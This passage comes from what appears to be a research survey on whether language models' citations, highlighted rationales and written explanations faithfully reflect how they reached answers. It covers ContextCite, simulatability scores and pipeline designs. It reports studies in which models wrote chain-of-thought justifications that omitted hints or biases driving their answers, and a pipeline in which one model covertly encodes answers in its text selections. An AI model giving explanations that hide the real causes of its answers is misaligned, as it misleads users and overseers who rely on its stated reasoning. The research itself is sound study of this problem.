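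The values at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, though one would expect them to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss infer that citing depends heavily on shallow cues such as matching names, and that it can run in parallel with answering. This would help explain why "Heath Ledger" received a citation to a cartoon.

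The evidence for the parallel process is incomplete because the researchers did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not check how far the two processes overlap. The right and wrong documents also differed mainly in their names and facts, so the experiment could not reveal many other cues.

These components partly control citing. Strengthening them by 20 percent restored more than 90 percent of missing citations in the simple examples. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, the same change raised the share of answers that cited exactly the required documents from 0.1 to 2.4 percent, so the model still nearly always cited the wrong set or used the wrong format. Making a model cite more often also doesn't make it use the documents more.

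### Changing the facts in the passages

The planting test doesn't show whether an answer came from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this by changing facts in the retrieved passages. Suppose the passages give 1932 as the year a bridge opened, and the model answers "1932". The researchers would replace 1932 with a false year, such as 1958, in every passage and title, and ask again. The model relied on the passages if it now answers "1958", and on memory if it still answers "1932".

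Among claims that could be classified this way, the share from memory was 1.2 percent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 13.3 percent for the largest one tested (14 billion). Larger models store more facts, so it makes sense that they rely on memory more often. Size is not the only factor, though, since Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share, 15.7 percent, compared with 8.2 percent for a Qwen model of similar size.

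The rates also depend on how wrong the new fact is. For the 14-billion-parameter model, 8.5 percent of claims came from memory when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and 17.6 percent when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model may rely on its passages unless they are implausible, so a test with false facts probably overstates how often it ignores its passages in normal use. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the false value, added the one from its memory, and said that the source seemed wrong. Such an answer gives a reader more information than a citation alone.

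Most claims from memory still had a citation. In the four models with 3 billion or more parameters, 89 to 100 percent of these claims had one, about the same share as for claims from the passages. These citations could not support the claims, because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect the claims the model had made from memory with ALCE's kind of support check, and did no better than guessing. The cited passages in this experiment contradicted those claims, so a good support check should have detected them. The result therefore shows a weakness of the checking models they used. They argue that the failure is unavoidable because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with it, which is true of ordinary passages but not of these. The ChatGPT answers with citations added afterwards are better evidence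 that a passage's support for a claim can't establish that the model used the passage.

### Finding sources by removing text

Researchers can remove parts of the text to see which ones a model's answer depended on, as in the tests of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, instead of asking the model for citations. The simplest version removes one sentence at a time and recalculates the probability of the original answer, so a text of 98 sentences requires 98 more runs of the model.

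Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a cheaper way. Their method removes a random selection of sentences, about half of them on average, and calculates the probability p of the original answer. After repeating this with other selections, it fits the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was left in and 0 if it was removed, and b is a constant. The weight wᵢ estimates how much sentence i contributed to the answer. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, which is reasonable because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough. These runs still add a lot of computation for a system that answers many questions, whereas a written citation needs no extra runs.

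Random removal also helps when a text repeats a fact, as the ferry passage does. Some random selections leave out one of the two sentences about the car deck, and the sentence about lane 3 then makes a clear difference. However, the formula just adds up the contributions, so it can only approximate cases like this, where one sentence's effect depends on another.

ContextCite can also find a sentence that the model misread, because it doesn't look for support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it with two small models on HotpotQA and two other datasets, and report that it effectively found the sentences responsible for an answer. They checked whether removing those sentences lowered the probability of the answer, and whether ContextCite's weights predicted the effect of other removals.

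Abbas and colleagues mention several later methods. AttriBoT reduces the computation needed to remove parts of the context one at a time, and SelfCite trains a model with a reward based on the effects of removing and keeping text. ARC-JSD compares the model's predictions with and without each sentence.

They also tested how well such methods can tell whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random claim of one kind above a random claim of the other, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667, depending on the model. The best method, which averaged about 0.79, compared the model's predictions for the disputed word, such as the year, with all the passages and with none.

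Even that isn't accurate enough for warning readers, because claims from memory are fairly rare. Suppose 10 of 100 claims come from memory, and a detector catches 7 of them but also flags 20 of the other 90. About three quarters of its warnings would be false.

Abbas and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to their detector measuring what information a model already had, not what it used to answer. If the model already had the answer, its confidence will be almost as high without the passages, even if it took the answer from them.

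## Does a written explanation say how the answer was reached?

Researchers can delete a supporting sentence from a document and see whether a model still gives the same answer. They can't run this test on a free-text explanation, because it isn't part of the input. For example, the sentence "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" doesn't appear in the hamburger question.

Experiments on free text therefore rely on less direct evidence. In some, an observer tries to predict a model's answers with and without seeing its explanations. In others, researchers change the input and compare the effect on the answer with the effect on the explanation. When a model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, researchers can also change that reasoning and let the model answer again.

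### Predicting an answer from its explanation

If an explanation describes how a model reaches its answers, it should make those answers easier to predict. Researchers call this simulatability and usually calculate it as

simulatability = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The observer, who can be a person or a trained model, sees the question both with and without the explanation. If an observer correctly predicts 60 of a model's 100 answers from the questions alone and 85 with the explanations, simulatability is the difference, 25 points.

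Explanations can be scored by how well they help an observer predict the model's answer. An explanation can score well just by containing the answer, which is called label leakage. One T5 model explained the answer "have fun" with "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". An observer who reads this will predict the answer correctly without learning why the model chose it.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). It sorts explanations by whether they leak the answer, meaning that an observer model can work out the answer from the explanation alone. It then averages the two groups' gains in accuracy with equal weight. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise accuracy from 60 to 90 percent, while the other 20 raise it from 60 to 65 percent. The plain score is 25 points, but LAS is (30 + 5) / 2 =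 17.5. Most of that 17.5 still comes from the leaking explanations, and if every explanation leaks, LAS is undefined because one group is empty.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, instead compare each explanation with a sentence that gives away the answer and does nothing else. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", this vacuous sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one observer model, g′, to predict the answer y from the vacuous sentence b, and another, g, to predict it from b and the explanation r together:

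REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

If the explanation raises the probability of the answer from 0.6 to 0.9, REV is 0.41. A vacuous explanation, which only repeats the question and answer, scores about zero, and one that points to a different answer scores below zero. LAS and plain simulatability were both high for vacuous explanations on ECQA, while REV was low.

However, the vacuous sentence already contains the answer. If the observer gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.99 after reading it, even a perfect explanation can't add more than 0.01. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, raise this problem and try to make the observer ignore leaked answers altogether. Their method has three steps:

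1. They train a small, simple model to predict the answer from the explanation alone. A model like this can learn little except shortcuts, so the words it relies on are probably the ones that leak the answer.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, which produces altered copies of the explanation. The correct answer stays the same in all copies.
3. They train the observer on all the copies and penalize it unless the same way of predicting works well on every one. The leaked words now differ between copies with the same correct answer, so the observer learns not to rely on them.

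The RORA score is the average log probability of the right answer with the explanation, minus the same average without it. Jiang and colleagues tested it on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The human-written facts explaining why Chuck Norris could ride a horse are that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. The researchers also made up explanations that leak the answer. The columns in the table use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a column.

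| Explanation | RORA | REV | LAS | Plain simulatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
| The same facts plus "The answer is True" | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 |
| Question and answer combined in one sentence | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 |
| "The answer is True" alone | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 |

Plain simulatability scores "The answer is True" almost three times as high as the facts about people and horses, and REV also scores it higher. RORA gives the facts about the same score with or without the leak, and gives much lower scores to the explanations that contain no facts.

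RORA's advantage is less clear for explanations by language models. People rated GPT-4's explanations highest, followed by those of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Flan-T5. RORA ranked the four models in the same order, but so did plain simulatability. REV ranked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 last.

Even with these corrections, simulatability does not test faithfulness. RORA gives good scores to facts that people collected, which contain no information about how any model reached its answer. REV and RORA mainly measure whether a text contains useful reasons for an answer, which is closer to support than to faithfulness.

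Results also depend on which answer the observer has to predict. Wiegreffe and colleagues used the right answer instead of the model's own. By their measure, human explanations raised an observer's accuracy on the three-choice version of CoS-E by 21.3 points, while a T5 model's explanations lowered it by 6.2. Part of that loss may come from explanations that fit T5's wrong answers, which mislead an observer trying to predict the right answer even if they accurately describe T5's mistake.

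### Adding noise to the input

Wiegreffe and colleagues developed two tests that don't depend on whether an explanation is convincing, and applied them to joint models (I→OR) based on T5. A joint model might learn to choose answers and to imitate human explanations as two separate skills. If so, something that disrupts its answers could leave its explanations intact, or vice versa.

In one test, they added random noise to the numbers that represent each word of the input. The model then had to answer and explain as usual. The table shows the results for the hamburger question as the variance of the noise increased.

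| Variance | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | have fun | having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do |
| 10 | have fun | eating a hamburger with friends is fun |
| 20 | no valid answer | a hamburger is a hamburger |
| 30 | "indigestion", repeated many times | none |

The same thing happened across the three-choice version of CoS-E. Accuracy fell most steeply between variances of 15 and 20, and the explanations were least useful to an observer model at 20. Above 20, the explanations' score rose again, although their text was getting worse. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the observer model had stopped using the gibberish and was answering from the question alone. They reached similar conclusions for the five-choice version and for e-SNLI.

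In the other test, the researchers used gradients to rank the input words by their influence on the answer, and separately by their influence on the explanation. They then hid the top 10, 20 or 30 percent of the words in one ranking, retrained the model on the incomplete texts and measured how much the other output worsened. Hiding the words that mattered most to the explanation reduced the accuracy of the answers more than hiding random words did, and the explanations likewise suffered more when the hidden words were those that mattered most to the answer.

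Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these properties as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, so a failure on either test would have been more informative than T5's success. Noise that makes a question unreadable would disrupt two separate models at about the same point. The ranking test is also easy to pass without a faithful explanation. The invented model that picks "have fun" whenever it appears among the choices, then writes about how enjoyable friends are, would probably pass it. The words "have fun" matter to both its answer and its explanation, but the explanation doesn't mention the rule.

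### Inserting words that change the answer

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, trained an editor to change a model's prediction by inserting words into the input, then checked whether the model's new explanation reflects those words. Suppose "help him breathe" is one of the choices for the hamburger question, and the model switches to it when the editor adds that a friend is choking. If the explanation is only that friends look after each other, it omits the choking and fails the test.

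They also tested explanations in the opposite direction, by building a new input from the reasons an explanation gives and checking whether the model still made the same prediction. If it didn't, those reasons were not enough to produce the prediction, even if a reader might find them convincing.

The insertion test assumes that the inserted words are the reason for the new answer. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) points out that, after the insertion, the model might base its new answer on another part of the text. An explanation that names this other part would be faithful but would fail the test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds that random insertions often produce irrelevant or unnatural inputs. A model's explanations of its answers to such inputs may not tell us much about how it explains its answers to ordinary ones.

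### Hints that a chain of thought leaves out

The explanations discussed so far all come after the answer or are part of the same output. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, but it isn't necessarily a record of how the model decided.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed that a written explanation can omit an important cause of the answer. They put biases into the prompts of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the right answer to every example question in the prompt was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Across 13 reasoning tasks, biases towards wrong answers lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote reasoning that justified the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the bias.

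The evidence comes from comparing a run with the bias to a run without it. If a model answers correctly without the bias and switches to the suggested answer with it, the bias caused the switch. Nobody has to judge whether the reasoning sounds honest, which meets Jacovi and Goldberg's requirement.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length before answering. They used six kinds of hints, including a professor's supposed opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

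A reader has little chance of noticing such an omission. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a multiple-choice maths problem, which it answered wrongly with option E. When given a hint towards the correct option, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. Someone who saw only that derivation would think the model had solved the problem unaided.

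A chain of thought that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but it can still contribute to the answer. Angdembay and colleagues cite later work by Zaman and Srivastava, who found that hints can influence the answer through the written reasoning even when the model never mentions them. Deriving B may have helped Llama settle on B, even though it derived B because of the hint.

Hint tests also work only if models follow the hints. Mayne and colleagues argue that this is becoming less common, so the tests provide less and less evidence about the strongest models. A low number of unmentioned hints could then mean either that a model reports its reasons well or that it rarely follows hints.

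### Shortening and corrupting the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off a model's written reasoning at different points and made the model answer immediately. They also inserted a mistake into one of the steps and let the model continue from there. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably didn't need the missing steps, or didn't follow the step with the mistake.

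The results varied greatly between tasks. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the answers with full reasoning and with no reasoning differed more than 60 percent of the time. On three of the other seven tasks, they differed less than 10 percent of the time. Larger models also depended less on their written reasoning for most tasks, as one would expect if they can answer more questions without writing anything down.

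But it is debatable whether a model that could do without a step has given an unfaithful explanation. Angdembay and colleagues examined a later score based on the same idea. It removes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer changes:

score = average of | P(answer | all steps) − P(answer | all steps but one) |

A high score should indicate faithful reasoning. The researchers tested this on FaithCoT-Bench, in which people had labelled nearly all of the 1,364 chains of thought by four models as faithful or unfaithful. The score ranked a random faithful chain above a random unfaithful one 34.9 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

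The error was clearest when the answer was correct. Chains that people judged faithful had an average score of 0.230, compared with 0.405 for chains they judged to be justifications after the fact. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved a problem can work out a removed step again, so the removal has little effect, while a model that only generates a justification for an answer depends more on the exact text. Comprehensiveness has the same weakness when a passage repeats a fact.

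Human labels are an awkward standard for faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, and people may have marked poor reasoning as unfaithful. They marked 45 percent of the chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, but only 14 percent of those with right answers. A wrong answer was at least as good a sign of an unfaithful chain as any of the automatic scores.

A language model that judged the chains by reading them agreed with people better than the step-removal score did. It ranked a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one 78 percent of the time. The figure was 83 percent for chains with right answers and 68 percent for those with wrong ones. Part of this agreement could be because the model and the people judged the same text by similar standards. However, the step-removal score also tended to rate unfaithful chains as more faithful than faithful ones on chains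 that Angdembay and colleagues produced with hints. They based those labels on changes in the models' answers, not on anyone's opinion of the text.

### Comparing explanations with internal calculations

Bhan and colleagues looked for an explanation's content inside the model. They asked two-hop questions without any documents, so the models had to answer from memory. For example, a model asked which country the director of the film *Persona* came from has to identify Ingmar Bergman and then recall that he came from Sweden. The explanation, which the model writes after its answer, should name this linking person. The researchers used a method that turns a model's internal values into words to check whether the same name appeared while the model was processing the question.

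| Model | Correct answers (%) | Explanations of correct answers whose linking entity appeared internally (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.1 | 48.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.6 | 60.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22.3 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.2 | 51.1 |

In one case, a model answered correctly and named Morris Halle in its explanation, but its internal values indicated Noam Chomsky, the right link. Checking only the answer would not have revealed this mismatch. The result shows that a model can work out the right intermediate step and still write down a different one.

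The percentages are hard to interpret as rates of faithfulness. A name can appear in a model's internal values without affecting the answer. If no name appears, the model may have taken a shortcut from *Persona* to Sweden, or the method may have failed to read the values. The models also answered few of the questions correctly, so the figures for correct answers cover a small and perhaps unusual set of questions.

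Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, removed a model's internal concepts to measure their effect on its answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal values into many features, each of which ideally represents one concept. They compared the features active when the model answered directly with those active when it answered after a chain of thought. Then they removed the shared features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

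Removing the shared features lowered the probability considerably more than removing the same number of other features. But the amount of overlap was a weak predictor of the size of the effect. An example with above-median overlap was only about 8 percent more likely than usual to have an above-median effect. Some concepts that affected the answer did not appear in the wording of the chain of thought.

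These features come from the point where the model gives its answer, and the researchers used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning. Some shared features may therefore represent the answer itself rather than the reasons for it. The experiment is better evidence that written reasoning can omit important concepts than that it is faithful.

### Do explanations predict what a model does next?

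In 2026, Mayne and colleagues used a different form of simulatability to make a case for explanations. In their version, an observer predicts a model's answer to a second, similar question. The observer already sees the model's answer to the original question, so an explanation can't help merely by revealing that answer.

One task is to decide whether a patient has heart disease, given a short description. If the model answers yes and its explanation gives the patient's age as the deciding factor, an observer can use this to predict the model's answer for a younger patient with the same symptoms. Both descriptions come from existing datasets, so the changes between them are realistic. They differ in at most two features.

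They adjusted the gain for how much room for improvement there was:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, the normalized gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 percent, which means the observer makes 30 percent fewer errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Explanations helped for every model. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, or 3.8 to 10.8 points of accuracy. The results were similar when the observers read the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations meant for users.

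These observers were language models, and they might have benefited from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by another model family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalized gain in percent.

| Model family | Model's own explanation | Explanation by another family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
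| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

A model's own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. The advantage can't come entirely from access to a hidden chain of thought, since the Gemma models don't write one.

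The table also supports a more modest reading. An outsider's explanation provided about nine tenths of the gain, so most of what helped the observers was information that another capable model could guess from the question and answer, such as that age matters for heart disease. An explanation can help with prediction because models tend to use similar reasons, and little of its value comes from knowledge of this particular model.

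Some explanations also made prediction worse. Between 5.8 and 15.1 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on, with the explanation that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so this principle could not have been the whole reason for its first choice.

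The average gain on such dilemmas was 6.0 percent, compared with 42.8 percent on a task about diabetes. Chance explains part of the remaining error, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that always predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would produce a gain of only 77.8 percent. The model's explanations produced a gain of 35.6 percent, so most of the shortfall had another cause.

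### Can larger models explain themselves better?

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked models to explain their answers by editing the input. A model that had classified a film review as positive had to make the smallest edit that would lead it to classify the review as negative. If replacing "gripping" with "dull" were enough, that would suggest the model had relied on "gripping". The researchers then gave the model the edited review to see whether its answer changed.

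The study tested ten models with between about 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and e-SNLI. With each doubling in size, the share of edits that changed the model's own answer rose by 12 percentage points. The edits mostly stayed close to the original texts, so the larger models didn't succeed simply by rewriting everything. The larger models also more often edited words that people had highlighted.

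Asking a model to name the key words before editing them made its edits smaller and closer to human highlights, but also less likely to change the answer. These explanations would have looked better if judged by agreement with people, even though they described the model's behaviour less well.

As with Mayne and colleagues' results, a model could succeed without self-knowledge. Replacing "gripping" with "dull" would change the label given by almost any competent classifier. A large model may choose good edits because it has learned how film reviews express opinions, and its answers may change as intended because it classifies reviews well. Testing each model with another model's edits would help to show whether success depends on self-knowledge or on general skill with reviews.

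Lanham and colleagues had found that larger models were usually less faithful, which seems to contradict this. But their experiments measured how much an answer depends on the written reasoning. A large model may need that reasoning less, yet be better at identifying which change to a text would alter its answer. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models, but not among the commercial ones.

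### The objection to existing tests

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for explanations that language models write about themselves. Their opinion paper revisits the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, and finds that language models violate all of them:

- A model can give different answers and explanations when it receives exactly the same input twice. A single changed answer may therefore be due to chance.
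- Removing a comma can change an answer, so a small edit may have an effect that has nothing to do with its meaning.
- A model may continue to give the same answer from memory after researchers remove the words that its explanation named.

They also doubt that a model can identify how it reached an answer. The model generates its explanation by the same process that produced the answer, without access to any record of that process. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

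These objections are stronger against tests that rely on one run and one deleted phrase than against Mayne and colleagues' experiment, which uses realistic descriptions and estimates the effect of chance. The small advantage of a model's own explanations is also evidence that a model has some special information about its decisions. Sensitivity to wording remains a problem, since a model may respond to a changed description in ways that no explanation could predict.

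Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers also judge explanations by whether they help people make decisions and act on them. But they acknowledge that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so researchers still need a better test of faithfulness.

The positive evidence from 2026 also comes mostly from tasks unlike question answering. Mayne and colleagues mainly test yes-or-no decisions about cases with a few listed features, where it is easy to find a similar case. A HotpotQA question has no similar case readily available, so someone would have to rewrite the documents to create one, and an observer might then need to know what the model remembers about the people in them.

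### Comparing both forms in the same model

No published study appears to score the faithfulness of supporting sentences and free-text explanations from the same model with the same measure. The results for the two forms come from different models, tasks and tests, so the 25 percent of hints that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned is not comparable with, for example, the share of HotpotQA answers that changed when researchers removed the marked facts.

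Fayyaz and colleagues come closest, but they compared two kinds of highlights, the words a model named and those identified from its internal calculations. After further training on e-SNLI, Llama-3-8B classified the examples much better, and the words identified by one gradient method agreed better with human highlights, with F1 rising from 44.6 to 49.2. But F1 for the words the model named fell from 43.1 to 30.0. The result concerns plausibility, but it shows that a model can improve at a task while the words it names as important agree less with human highlights.

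Mayne and colleagues' method could allow a fair comparison of supporting sentences and free-text explanations, because an observer can read either. Researchers could ask a model a question about a document and collect both from it. They would then change a fact in the document and have observers predict the new answer using one or the other. Observers in both conditions would need to see the full document, so that the supporting sentences could help only by showing which parts mattered to the model. The free text would also have to be about as long as the supporting sentences, since a longer explanation can include more clues.

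## Can the answer be made to depend on its explanation?

Researchers can build a system in which the answer has to depend on its explanation, instead of testing whether it did. In a pipeline for extracted text, one model selects part of a passage and a second model answers from that part alone. The rest of the passage can then affect the answer only through the first model's choice.

### Selecting text without human markings

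Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built an early system of this kind to predict star ratings from beer reviews. They had the reviewers' ratings but no markings showing which words justified each rating. For a beer given five stars for its look, the system should learn to select a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and predict the rating from it.

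A first network, the generator, gives each word a probability of being selected, and the program draws a selection from these probabilities. A second network, the encoder, predicts the rating from the selected words. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (selected words) + λ₂ × (switches)

A switch is a point where the text changes from selected to unselected words or back. The researchers choose λ₁ and λ₂ to set how much length and switches count. Without the second term, the generator could select the whole review. The third term favours phrases because they have fewer switches than scattered words. The phrase about the colour has six words and two switches, while six scattered words would have twelve switches.

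A word is either in the selection or not, so training can't adjust a selection in small steps as it adjusts a probability. Instead, the program samples several selections and makes the ones with a low loss more probable, which is a form of reinforcement learning.

Of the words the system selected for look, 96.3 percent came from sentences that people had labelled as being about look. The figure was 95.1 percent for smell and 80.2 percent for palate. Words chosen by attention weights had lower figures of 80.6, 88.4 and 65.3 percent, respectively. These figures measure plausibility, but the pipeline design guarantees that the encoder received only the selected words.

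Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found this kind of joint training unreliable. They rebuilt the system with BERT and trained it on film review sentences from five random starting points. Its F1 score ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. Their own method, FRESH, trains the parts separately:

1. They train a model on full passages and use its attention weights or gradients to score the importance of each word.
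2. They keep the highest-scoring words in each passage, or the highest-scoring unbroken stretch, up to a fixed length.
3. They train a new model on these extracts alone, and this model gives the answers.

The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the first model. Even if attention weights misrepresent what that model relied on, the new model receives only the extract.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100. For each dataset, it shows the best of four versions of FRESH and the better of two versions of joint training, which gives FRESH a slight advantage.

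| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (answer choices to judge true or false) | 20% | 68 | 64 | 67 |
| Movie Reviews | 30% | 95 | 87 | 94 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 10% | 73 | 53 | 68 |
| AG News (topics of news articles) | 20% | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| SST (single sentences from film reviews) | 20% | 90 | 74 | 81 |

FRESH lost only one point on MultiRC and Movie Reviews. It lost nine points on SST, whose sentences average 17 words, so the second model had to classify most of them from three or four words.

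Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't show why the first part selected a particular extract or how the second part used it. The guarantee covers only the passage. On MultiRC, the answering model also receives the question and the proposed answer, and it may rely on those more than on the extract.

### Answering from one sentence at a time

A single network can also choose the explanation and answer the question. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, split each document into sentences and had BERT answer the question from each sentence separately. They also had it answer from the question alone, because some questions need no text. The system outputs the answer with the highest confidence and gives the sentence that produced it as the explanation.

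This method needs no human markings either. If lᵢ is the loss for the answer from sentence i, training minimises

loss = w₁l₁ + w₂l₂ + … + wₙlₙ

The weights, w, add up to 1 and are larger for the sentences from which BERT answers more confidently. Suppose the question is whether the day ferry carries cars. The loss is 0.1 for the sentence about 60 cars, 0.9 for one about the café and 1.1 for one about the company's history. The weighted total is 0.70 with equal weights and 0.28 with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Training therefore makes BERT answer more confidently from sentences that lead to the right answer than from the others.

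The table compares BERT reading the full document, a pipeline trained on human markings, and the one-sentence method trained with and without those markings. The last column gives the one-sentence method's agreement with human markings, as F1 over sentences, when trained without them.

| Dataset | Correct, full document | Correct, pipeline | Correct, one sentence, no markings | Correct, one sentence, with markings | Agreement, no markings |
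|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims to check) | 90.2 | 87.8 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 79.7 |
| MultiRC | 67.7 | 65.0 | 66.8 | 69.1 | 21.4 |
| Movie Reviews | 90.1 | 86.0 | 60.6 | 85.8 | 40.4 |

On FEVER, the method barely reduced accuracy and mostly found the sentences that people had marked. It failed on film reviews. Glockner and colleagues attribute this mainly to reviewers discussing both good and bad points, which means a confident judgement from one sentence can easily be wrong.

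On MultiRC, the model did almost as well with one sentence as BERT did with the full document, even though every question requires at least two sentences according to the human markings. Only about a third of the sentences it chose were among the marked ones, and this share varied widely between training runs. The model was evidently using shortcuts, and BERT may well have used similar ones with the full document. Here a faithful explanation is useful because it lets a reader see that the answer came from a sentence that doesn't justify it.

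Multi-hop questions are difficult for this method. The researchers also tried pairs of sentences, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the set. The "Apple" question, for example, has five marked sentences. If the ten paragraphs of a HotpotQA question have four sentences each, there are 780 possible pairs and 658,008 possible sets of five.

### The selector can settle the answer

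DeYoung and colleagues considered pipelines faithful by construction, since the second model receives only the selected text. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object that this is not enough, because the first model receives the whole passage and can determine the answer, then encode it for the second model in its choice of text.

Suppose two models train together on passages about ferry companies and questions about whether the night ferry takes cars. Every passage begins with the company's history and ends with its phone number.

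| Evidence in the full passage | Sentence the first model selects | Second model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The night ferry is the same ship as the day ferry, which has room for 60 cars. | "The company was founded in 1962." | yes |
| The night ferry carries foot passengers only. | "Call 555 0142 to book." | no |

The second model has learned that a founding date means "yes" and a phone number means "no". The system gets every question right, and its selections are short and unbroken, so the loss that Lei and colleagues used would be low. The second model's answer also depends completely on the selected sentence, so swapping the two sentences changes the answer. But the system did not use the founding date to work out that the ferry takes cars.

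A reader would notice that a phone number is a strange reason, but a less obvious signal could be more misleading. If the first model reads that the ferry carries only foot passengers but selects "The night ferry has a smaller crew", the reader may believe the smaller crew was the reason for the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe the problem as a mismatch between the steps that actually led to the system's answer and the steps people infer from the highlights. People assume that the system used the highlighted words to reach its answer, but in the ferry example it produced the answer first and selected the words afterwards.

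Joint training encourages such a code because it rewards both models when the answer is right. FRESH removes this incentive by fixing its selections before the answering model is trained. That model can still use any accidental link between the kind of text selected and the right answer. The one-sentence method blocks the code in the table because BERT scores each sentence without the others as input, and it can't determine from a founding date alone whether cars are allowed.

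Jain and colleagues replaced the second model with people, which offers a partial check. People who saw only FRESH's extracts from MultiRC judged 69 percent of the proposed answers correctly, compared with 65 percent when they saw random stretches of the same length and 87 percent when they saw human-marked text. The extracts often lacked the evidence a person would need, although the answering model did almost as well with them as with the full passage. The model's performance doesn't prove that the extracts carried a signal, because the model may have answered from the question and the proposed answer alone.

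### Why free text suits a pipeline less well

A free-text pipeline has the same two steps, but the first model writes the explanation instead of selecting it. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this with T5 and found two separate problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last three rows, the answering model had learned from human explanations and did not see the question. For CoS-E, it always saw the answer choices.

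| What the answering model read | CoS-E, three choices | CoS-E, five choices | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanation and question | 90.42 | 80.84 | 98.72 |
| Human explanation | 84.84 | 68.63 | 97.67 |
| Joint model's explanation | 62.00 | 53.15 | 90.52 |
| Explanation written before an answer was chosen | 53.47 | 45.45 | 89.11 |

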